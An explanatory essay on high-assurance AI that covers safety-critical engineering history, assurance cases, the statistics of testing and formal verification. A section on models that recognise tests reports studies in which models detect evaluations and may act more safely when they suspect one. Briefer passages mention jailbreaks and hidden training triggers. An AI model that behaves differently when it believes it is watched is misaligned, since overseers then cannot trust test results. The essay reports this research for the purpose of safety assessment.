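# High-assurance AI and the case for transparency, formal verification and human assessability

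## What is being proposed and where it came from

High-assurance AI is the proposal that people should use advanced AI systems only when the evidence of their safety is at least as strong as regulators demand for aircraft controls or reactor protection. High assurance means very strong confidence that a system has a stated property, justified by evidence available before the system is used. Advocates name three things that would make such evidence possible. Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect and understand a system's workings. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Human assessability is the degree to which competent people can judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the safety claim.

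### Specifications, tests and proofs

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, wreck equipment or damage the environment. Nusser (2009), quoted in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, adds that a wrong decision in such a system usually cannot be corrected afterwards. Examples include flight controls, pacemakers and passenger lifts, which can crush someone if they move with their doors open.

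A small program controls the lift by reading the buttons and door sensors and switching the motor and door lock. Before engineers can say whether the program is safe, they need a specification, which is a statement of what the lift must or must not do. It has to be precise enough to check the program against, so "The motor never runs while a door is unlocked" is much better than "The lift should be safe". A specification becomes formal when engineers write it in mathematical notation and define every term.

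A test is a trial run with a check on the result. To test a lift, for example, an inspector props a door open on each floor, presses the buttons and checks that the motor stays off. This can reveal a fault, but if the motor never starts, the inspector has learned only about those runs. Ten floor buttons can be pressed or unpressed in 1,024 combinations, and the order and timing of the presses add far more, so an inspector can try only a small fraction of them.

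A proof works from the rules of the program. Suppose the controller changes one thing at a time and obeys two rules:

- it switches the motor on only if the doors are locked;
- it unlocks a door only if the motor is off.

The lift starts with its doors locked and its motor off, so the specification holds at the start. If it holds at any moment, it also holds after the next step. Switching the motor on leaves the doors locked, by the first rule. Unlocking a door leaves the motor off, by the second. Switching the motor off or locking a door cannot produce the forbidden combination either. So no sequence of steps can break the specification, however long it is and whatever buttons people press. This short argument covers more cases than any inspector could check. But it applies only to the lift as the two rules describe it, so it does not cover a broken latch that still registers as locked.

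That controller is a hand-designed program, meaning that an engineer wrote each rule and can point to it. Suppose the manufacturer wants the lift to use a camera to detect whether the doorway is clear. Nobody knows how to write a rule, in terms of pixel brightness, that distinguishes an empty doorway from one with a child's arm or a dog's lead in it. So the manufacturer collects many thousands of pictures, labels each one "clear" or "blocked", and runs a training procedure on a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The procedure changes the parameters until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. The result is called a learned system because its behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data.

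Engineers can still test the network by showing it new pictures and counting its mistakes. The proof is harder to carry over because there is no short list of rules to check one by one. Engineers can read every parameter, but as Rodvold wrote of neural networks in 1999, in a passage that MIRI also quotes, a developer who inspects those quantities learns little about why a particular result came out. The specification is also a problem because "the doorway is clear" has no exact definition in pixels, and with one the manufacturer would probably not have needed to train a network.

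### Boden, Fox and the hand-written program

Calls for AI programs to be open to inspection predate current AI by several decades. Margaret Boden, who taught philosophy and psychology at the University of Sussex, made one in 1977. She compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms working but not enough to stop them. She asked whether some ways of writing programs would tend to keep humans in control. Part of her answer, in the extract that MIRI reprints, was that "programs should be intelligible and explicit", so that a reader could see what is going on without digging through obscure procedures.

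Boden (1977) likewise looked for precautions in how people write and present programs. She based her article, *Social implications of intelligent machines*, on a chapter of her book from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*. The precautions suited the programs of the time, which people mostly wrote by hand. If nobody could follow such a program, the programmers could in principle have written it more clearly.

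Even so, hand-written programs were becoming hard to follow. Boden returned to the problem in a paper for a 1983 meeting, published in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983). She was largely concerned with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, for instance to diagnose a disease. Some large AI systems had taken several person-years to write, and their programmers might since have retired or died. Computer scientists who inherited such a system often could not fully explain how it worked, which made it hard to evaluate or change. Boden asked for documentation that would make clear what a program was doing. She also saw a limit to how far these systems could grow. As programmers keep adding rules independently of one another, the interactions between the rules become too difficult to control,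 and the system becomes less reliable and harder to understand, even if every rule is readable.

John Fox, who trained as an experimental psychologist, approached the question through medicine. He joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London in 1981 to work on medical AI. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) described growing public concern about errors by such systems, especially catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. It cited a 1989 report from a group chaired by Boden in connection with calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical settings. Fox set two conditions of his own. If a decision leads to an error, people must be able to find out why, and where practical and appropriate, a skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the system. To make this possible, he wanted a system to be able to examine its own options, data, assumptions and conclusions,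 as well as the decision's goal and the method it was following. This is quite close to what human assessability now means, although Fox was thinking about single decisions and the present proposal concerns the whole case for putting a system into use.

Three years later, in *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*, Fox (1993) argued that many branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because they had strong design theories. These theories let designers predict how a system would fail, and the limits of its performance, before it was built. AI had no comparable theories, and Fox thought that exact specification languages and verification procedures might be a way to develop them. He cited other researchers' points that a formal language removes ambiguity and lets designers derive properties of a design before a working program exists.

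Fox supported the proposal, but his statement of it, one of the earliest, also raised one of the main objections. He acknowledged that formal methods were slow and difficult to use, and perhaps practical only for fairly modest applications. A proof could also be no better than the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards of actual use. Every real system is to some extent open to an environment that nobody can monitor exhaustively, so some of those hazards will come as a surprise. Fox made the same criticism of hazard analysis, testing and fault-tolerant design, which all depend on long-range predictions by the design team.

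Fox also tried to put the idea into practice. In the early 1990s he set up the RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project, which aimed to produce a general design for software agents at least as trustworthy as people in comparable tasks. In *Safe and Sound*, his 2000 book with Subrata Das, he urged designers to ask whether their systems work "for good reasons" as well as whether they work.

In a 2014 MIRI interview, *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox said that the clinical tools had succeeded but that his efforts to get commercial products to manage safety actively had made too little progress. He called it naïve to have assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, which must show that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it. Suppliers had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and he concluded that the AI business would probably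 need regulation in much the same way as the pharmaceutical business. This is one man's account of his own field, but it suggests that the technical difficulty of proofs was only part of what held the idea back.

### MIRI and the high-assurance engineers

The interviewer was Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2013 and 2014 MIRI collected the older literature and interviewed people who built systems that must not fail. Muehlhauser summarised what he took to be the common view, which was that testing gives some confidence in a black box, transparent systems allow further checks, and logic-based AI tends to be more transparent than statistical AI. He raised several doubts about that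 last comparison. The resulting suggestion was to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods more transparent.

Kathleen Fisher managed a programme on high-assurance vehicles and devices at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. She explained in an interview with MIRI why her programme designed systems from scratch. Researchers had tried for decades to prove programs correct, with very little success until recently, and had learned that existing code is much harder to verify than code written with verification in mind. One reason is that a program's correctness often depends on facts that only the programmer knows. In the lift, such a fact might be that the door never unlocks while the motor runs. If nobody records it, whoever attempts the proof years later has to rediscover it. The other reason is that programmers can often write the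 same function in several ways, and those who expect to verify it will choose the one that makes the proof easy.

Fisher also expected safety work to lag behind, because nobody is interested in securing a capability before someone has shown it is possible, and because security adds costs while new capabilities bring in profit.

If verification has to start with the design, it matters a great deal who builds the first AGI and how. Muehlhauser made this argument in a strategy conversation in October 2013, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. He said that autopilot engineers accept extra effort to use an architecture that yields guarantees about behaviour. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a big jumble of machine learning and narrow algorithms, a very different kind of architecture.

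Two of the other participants were not persuaded. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought safety could be added later in development if people did more technical work on it. Building it in from the start would need the least technical work but much more effort to convince the builders. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could say exactly what went on inside one of its components, such as a neural-network vision system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow, largely agreed about vision. He could accept opaque parts that only supply information, but he worried about opaque parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the system itself.

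### From logic to neural networks

In 2013, people could still hope that logic-based AI would keep up with less transparent approaches. The knowledge in a logic-based system is written by people as statements with exact meanings, which can be used in proofs. Logical methods were already widely used in safety-critical fields such as medicine, though they were much rarer elsewhere. Advocates of high assurance could reasonably ask researchers to favour this more transparent branch of AI.

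That choice has largely gone. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that people use to answer questions, write software and operate computers. They are opaque like the lift's camera, but on a vastly greater scale, and they do more than supply information to another program that decides. Many of their uses would fall on the worrying side of Yudkowsky's dividing line. Boden's remedy of writing in a clearer style no longer fits either, because people don't write the parameters. On Steinhardt's scale, the builders have already passed the early stages, which leaves the larger share of the technical work still to do.

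Papers from 2023 and 2024 revived the proposal in a form that doesn't require the AI itself to consist of readable logical rules. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for using powerful AI to produce proofs that simple, trustworthy programs can check. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to a family of proposals for quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world.

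When Muehlhauser asked how anyone could verify a system that learns, Kathleen Fisher described a precedent from ordinary engineering. A simple monitor watches the intelligent system and hands control to a basic one if the intelligent system seems about to leave its safe limits. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the basic system, which she thought was achievable with the technology of the time. For the lift, they would leave the camera's network unproved and prove that the motor cannot run with a door unlocked, whatever the network outputs.

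The equivalent of the door lock is less clear for a system with general abilities. Fox told MIRI that existing methods would help with specialist systems in situations their designers can anticipate, but that people will expect general systems to handle hazards their designers have not thought of. He thought guarantees for AGI might be impossible even in principle, and said nobody yet had a clear computational account of what "safe" means.

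## What high assurance means and why testing alone does not reach it

High assurance means having good grounds for saying that a system is safe, and a system can be safe without it. Suppose two buildings have the same model of lift with the same controller, and both lifts are equally safe. One owner has the specification, the proof, the test records and an inspector's report on the door latches. The other bought the lift second-hand without any papers, so only the first owner has high assurance.

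Assurance is distinct from the properties it concerns, such as reliability, safety and security, because engineers can have strong or weak evidence for any of them. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, so a lift that never moves is quite safe but unreliable. Security is resistance to people who try to make the system misbehave, for instance by using a stolen override key. Trust is an attitude, and people's trust in a lift may not match how good it is.

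The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes safety from assurance in terms of probability. A system has some actual chance of failing dangerously, but in general nobody knows it, and an assessor can only work out a probability that reflects the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of telephone switches in the American Bell system, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Years of service from many copies had shown how reliable the switches were, but it is harder to say whether anyone could have justified the same confidence in them before they went into use.

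### How engineers grade assurance

Aviation authorities approve the software in airliners mainly through a document called DO-178C. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a piece of software failed. This sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet, such as tracing each line of code back to a requirement. For some objectives, someone who did not do the work must check it.

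| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety or performance | 69 | 18 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

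"Level A" therefore means that a failure would be worst, not that the system is safest, and this is why the developers had to produce the most evidence.

Computer security has a similar scale. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard in force since 1999, evaluators grade products from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, they test the product against its documentation, which they can do without the developer's help. EAL4 is about the highest grade a company can economically reach with an existing product. Windows 7 and several other commercial operating systems reached EAL4. In the 1990s, vendors reported spending $1 million to $2.5 million on comparable evaluations. EAL7 involves extensive formal analysis, which in practice restricts it to products with a very narrow function.

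The grade covers only the security features that the manufacturer lists in a document called the security target, so a product with a high grade and a short list may be a worse choice than one with a lower grade that lists the right features. Little or no published evidence shows that products with higher grades provide their security features more reliably.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained of the same gap in IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems. They found it astonishing that the people who depend on the standard still could not agree on what its recommended practices showed about a finished system. They had criticized the predecessor of DO-178C just as harshly. In their paraphrase, which some people called a caricature, regulators demanded a very low probability of failure, accepted that nobody could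 prove it, and then certified the software by some other, insufficient method. *Design for Validation*, for example, quotes the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

Still, airliners have been very safe, which is some evidence that the practices work, even if nobody can say how much each one contributes.

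### From hazards to an assurance case

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers build up the evidence for critical systems such as flight control and reactor shutdown. Robin Bloomfield works at City, University of London, and John Rushby at the research institute SRI.

Engineers begin by listing hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of harm. In the lift, one hazard is that the car moves while a door is open. The engineers then change the design to remove each hazard or make it less serious. A change can introduce a new hazard, such as the failure of a fire-suppression system, so they repeat the process several times. They also separate the parts that prevent harm from the parts that only provide the service, and keep the safety parts as small as they can. They need very strong evidence that the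 lift's door lock works, but much less for the program that decides which floor to visit first.

This work produces requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world, and specifications, which state how each component must behave. Engineers then have to show that:

- meeting the requirements would make the system safe in its actual surroundings;
- the specifications satisfy the requirements;
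- the finished system satisfies the specifications;
- anything else in the system, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that stating the assumptions about the system's surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. Engineers could in principle do the other three tasks perfectly, but not this one.

An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing a main claim about a system, such as "This lift will not crush a passenger in the doorway". An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones: the controller never runs the motor while a latch registers as open, the latches register correctly, and nobody can bypass the lock without a key. Evidence supports each smaller claim. It might be a proof for the first, a hundred thousand openings and closings for the second, and an inspection of the cabinet for the third. People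 often call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

The structure lets someone who doubts the main claim follow the argument down to the step that looks weak and ask for better evidence there. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to do this deliberately as part of preparing the case.

### Understanding a component or guarding it

An assurance case of this kind depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding. The developers must know how the system works, what could go wrong, and why their precautions are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective.

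A learned component such as the lift's camera network does not fit it, because engineers cannot explain the network's answers. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that developers can only hope that a system that works on the training examples will also work on similar ones. From the dependability perspective, they cannot give strong assurance of this. They should rely on the network as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components that they do understand, like Fisher's monitor.

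Supporters of the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, think developers can gain some confidence in the learned component itself by analysing, testing and restricting it in the right ways. Most practical designs fall between the two perspectives and differ in how much the assurance case relies on the learned component.

Staying at the dependability end is hard because guards need information too. Suppose a guard in a self-driving car checks each planned manoeuvre for collisions. It needs the positions of other road users, which the car gets from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses a cyclist, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

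One approach is to add a simpler safety system with its own sensors. Automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, combines ordinary control theory with a simple sensor such as radar. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it may brake when there is no danger, or brake so hard that the car behind hits the braking car.

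Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a layer between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the middle layer, the emergency brake would slam on at the last moment. The middle layer detects an unidentified object earlier and changes lanes as a precaution. This layer uses machine learning, so nobody can give strong assurance for it either, but its only task is to make emergency stops less frequent.

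General-purpose language models are harder to guard because, as Fox said of general systems, their developers can't foresee all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and say these models have no model of the world, although they allow that implicit ones may emerge in training. Developers would be unable to foresee all the hazards whether or not language models have a model of the world.

### How much a clean test record shows

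If engineers cannot explain why a component works, they can still run it for a long time and count failures. They can then calculate how much assurance this testing provides.

Assume that failures happen at random at a steady average rate of λ per hour, and that the tests resemble real use. The probability of seeing no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n, this probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to produce a clean record. So after n hours without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. (The exact figure is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

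Regulators require catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is about one failure per billion hours. Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Failure-free hours | One copy | 1,000 copies | A million copies |
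|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours | 11 seconds |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | 125 days |

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by calculating how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. If an observer starts with no opinion about the system and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so they concluded that an observer who wants even a 50:50 chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion failure-free hours, which would take around 115,000 years.

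The same arithmetic applies to miles. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles, provided that people use it in the same conditions. "Probably" is about right, since the confidence that the rate is below one per million is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The 95% bound is three failures per million miles. A car that failed once every million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing this test.

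Fatal accidents are much rarer than interventions. American drivers have a little over 10 per billion miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. To show that it was a hundred times better, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is closer to what the public would accept, it would need about 30 billion. They quote Herbert Diess, who ran Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's current road deaths, would be a disaster.

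### Ways round the limit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers should expect to wait to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined several ways to avoid such long tests.

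Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement does not make the testing time practical. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Assuming that this trend would continue, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The big faults turn up first, and each later one takes longer to find and matters less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They add that any repair may introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply carry over the confidence they had before it.

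Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. If failures were independent and each version failed once in a million runs, two of the three would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then demonstrate a tiny failure rate by testing each version for a reasonable time. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Measuring the benefit of several versions in a particular case would require the same impossibly long tests.

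Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft makers still get their systems certified. Suppose the design work, reviews and proofs leave assessors 95% confident that the software has no critical faults. If it runs for n hours without failing, they can reasonably expect about 10n more hours without failure. At first only a few aircraft of the new type are flying, so the assessors may need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing will provide. The first year's record then supports the second year, and so on as the fleet grows.

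Testing is worth much more to people who already have good reasons to expect success. A better theory of structures gave bridge engineers such reasons. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had that theory, fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade.

It is less clear that software engineers are entitled to start with 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n previous projects. An observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 95% only after 18 successes in a row. In 2011 they added that formal methods had improved but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, which they regarded as a missed opportunity.

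For a learned system, the main difficulty is justifying the starting confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the tenfold rule applies when developers lack the understanding that would justify it. Without the rule, developers can claim only the 3/n bound.

### A million copies

AI developers can reasonably reply that, unlike aircraft makers, they can run a million copies of a system at once. A million copies accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days, and some tests also run faster than real time.

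The older papers do not rule this out. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could be enough to meet their target for a system that takes one input a day, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They excluded such slow systems because they were writing about flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The 342,000-year figure is therefore not a decisive objection to testing AI.

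But an hour of testing counts only if someone would notice a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned that as tests grow longer, the main source of doubt becomes the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result is right. It is easy to tell whether a lift has moved with its door open, but much harder to tell whether a long piece of medical advice contains a dangerous error, and nobody can read 3 billion hours of output. If an automatic checker catches only one failure in a hundred, the bound rises from 3/n to 300/n, and the testing time rises from 125 days to 34 years.

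Developers could instead release the system and let users report what goes wrong. A million copies that each fail once in a million hours will produce about one failure an hour, so the problem would soon become obvious. This is a sensible way to find minor errors, such as wrong opening hours for restaurants. But when failures kill people, it means letting people die to collect evidence that high assurance requires before release.

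The million copies also share every fault because their parameters are identical. They will all give the same kind of wrong answer to the same kind of input, whereas door latches in different buildings wear out one at a time. If a news event or a software update produces that input everywhere, the copies may all fail on the same afternoon. Running them side by side for 125 days gives a great many hours of operation, but all from the same four months. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining several different models to detect malicious inputs, and note that a joint failure would be very unlikely if the models failed independently. Knight and Leveson's result gives reason to doubt that they would, particularly if the developers trained them on similar data.

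The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Even ordinary software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to the other. Conditions may also change after the test. A difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift. For example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million clean miles would then have been driven under conditions that no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should assume such shifts will happen, because the AI will itself help create new situations.

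Attackers are a worse problem, because a failure rate is an average over the inputs people happen to provide. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a trillion. Random testing will almost certainly miss that request, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone might also plant a hidden trigger during training, and researchers have shown how to make one that is cryptographically hard to detect.

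### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a lift, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because a test often looks different from ordinary use and the model may respond to that. Dalrymple and colleagues said in 2024 that testing would struggle to rule this out. Researchers have since measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 evaluations and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, with a few short questions about whether each record came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

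These figures measure what the models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would detect unprompted. The sample of real sessions came from public sources and may not match a company's actual traffic. The researchers also found that all the models tended to classify sessions written by Claude models as real use, so such tests partly measure writing style.

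Models that anyone can download did less well in another study. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them and found that 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

Models also mention tests without being asked about them. According to Li and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of test runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs that GPT-5.2 had recognised a test were between a hundred and a thousand times more common in traditional alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, than in ordinary use.

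It is less certain how much this changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) reports experiments in which language models controlled robots in simulation. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other episodes. If this pattern holds more widely, tests will make such systems look safer than they are. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, but it still carried out a hazardous pour.

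Other experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed a model's safety-relevant behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to detect tests, its tendency to act differently in them and the ease of controlling that tendency vary independently. A low detection score therefore doesn't prove that the test results will carry over to real use.

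Developers also can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the company's model says it is in a test, and warns that a low count is not evidence that the model hasn't noticed.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, extra hours of testing do not help. The n in 3/n should include only the hours in which the model did not recognise the test, and the developer does not know how many there were. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish detection scores alongside their safety results, and that any safety case relying on an easily recognised test allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently elsewhere.

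More realistic tests would help too. In the GPT-5.2 study, simulated deployments came much closer to production traffic than traditional evaluations did on all the measures of test recognition. Simulation should work best for everyday requests, because developers have plenty of real ones to imitate. They have few or no real examples of an AI system with the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they have to invent the situation, and invented situations are much harder to make look real.

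## What a formal proof does and does not establish

A proof like the one about the lift does not depend on a sample of test runs. But it is a proof about a description of the system, and if that description is wrong, the proof can be correct and still leave people no safer.

### A drug pump, step by step

Some hospital patients press a button on a pump to give themselves a dose of painkiller through a vein. Too much of the drug can stop their breathing. Suppose the doctors decide that 10 units an hour is safe, and the manufacturer sets out to prove that its pump never delivers more.

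The engineers begin with the specification. They write, "In any clock hour, the pump delivers at most 10 units", where a clock hour runs, for example, from 2:00 until just before 3:00. Then they need a model of the program, which is a mathematical description of what it does. Their model has three rules:

- each dose is at most 2 units;
- the program counts the doses and refuses to give another once the count reaches 5;
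- the count returns to 0 at the start of each clock hour and at no other time.

The proof uses two quantities, the count and the total amount delivered since the hour began. Both start at 0. Each dose adds 1 to the count and at most 2 to the total, so the total is never more than twice the count. The count never exceeds 5, so the total never exceeds 10.

Anyone can check this by eye, but a proof about a real program may have thousands of steps. Engineers therefore write it in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a small program that tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker does not have to find the proof, so it does not matter whether an expert or a language model wrote it. Length also matters much less. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky observed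 that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the logical system is consistent.

If a patient takes five doses just before 3:00 and five more just after, the pump delivers 10 units in each clock hour, as the engineers proved, but the patient receives 20 units within minutes. The proof is sound, but the specification is wrong because the doctors meant the limit to apply to any 60-minute period and the engineers applied it to each clock hour.

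The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it. The program stores the times of the last five doses and refuses another until more than 60 minutes have passed since the earliest of them. Any six consecutive doses then take more than 60 minutes, so no 60-minute period contains more than five. Noticing the problem is harder, and the proof checker doesn't help because it accepts the original proof every time.

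The model can also be wrong. The engineers assumed that the pump delivers what the program commands, but suppose a worn valve lets through 2.5 units whenever the program commands 2. Five doses then deliver 12.5 units instead of 10, even though the engineers have corrected the specification and the program follows it. To discover the error, someone has to measure what comes out of the tube.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the real system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes the specification, the verification tools, the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions), and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on. For the pump, the trusted base also includes the valve and the clock. If the clock jumps forward an hour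 in spring, even the repaired program will treat recent doses as more than an hour old and allow five more immediately.

### What verified software has achieved

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel manages the computer's memory and controls what each program may use, so a fault in it can undermine every program that runs on it. Researchers in Sydney proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000. The work took around 20 person-years, including building the tools. Pike (2016) adds in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design* that seL4 is also free of "undefined behavior", meaning operations whose results the C language does not define.

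That proof covered the source code, but a computer runs the instructions that a compiler makes from it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, pointed out that a faulty compiler could undermine the work on seL4. Their tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs that each had exactly one correct result. They built each program with several compilers and compared the outputs when it ran. If one compiler's version gave a different output from most of the others, that compiler was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning for some valid program. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, produced code that compared 1 with 255 and gave 1 as the larger.

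CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces do what the C program requires. In 2009, Xavier Leroy, who led the work, estimated that it had taken about three person-years. The testing tool Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, as it had in other compilers, but in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler in which the testers could no longer find such bugs, despite using about six years of processor time, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). This is unusually good evidence for formal verification because outsiders gave verified and unverified compilers the same tests. Regehr, one of the testers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its developers described the C language and the x86 processor correctly.

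DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), led by Kathleen Fisher, tested verified software against human attackers. Researchers had already taken control of an ordinary car through its Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile connections, and could disable the brakes. Most of their attacks relied on a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever comes next. Programmers have known about this error since at least 1972.

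Pike's team of three engineers had 18 months to build an autopilot for a drone. They designed programming languages in which errors such as buffer overflows cannot occur, rather than trying to prove everything about the autopilot. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program in an ordinary language has a given interesting property, but such procedures exist for languages that are weak enough. An autopilot rarely needs the full power of an ordinary language. An experienced team of attackers then received full access to the system, including the source code. Pike writes that the attackers mostly failed to find vulnerabilities, and that a government official thought Pike's team had probably built the most secure drone in the world.

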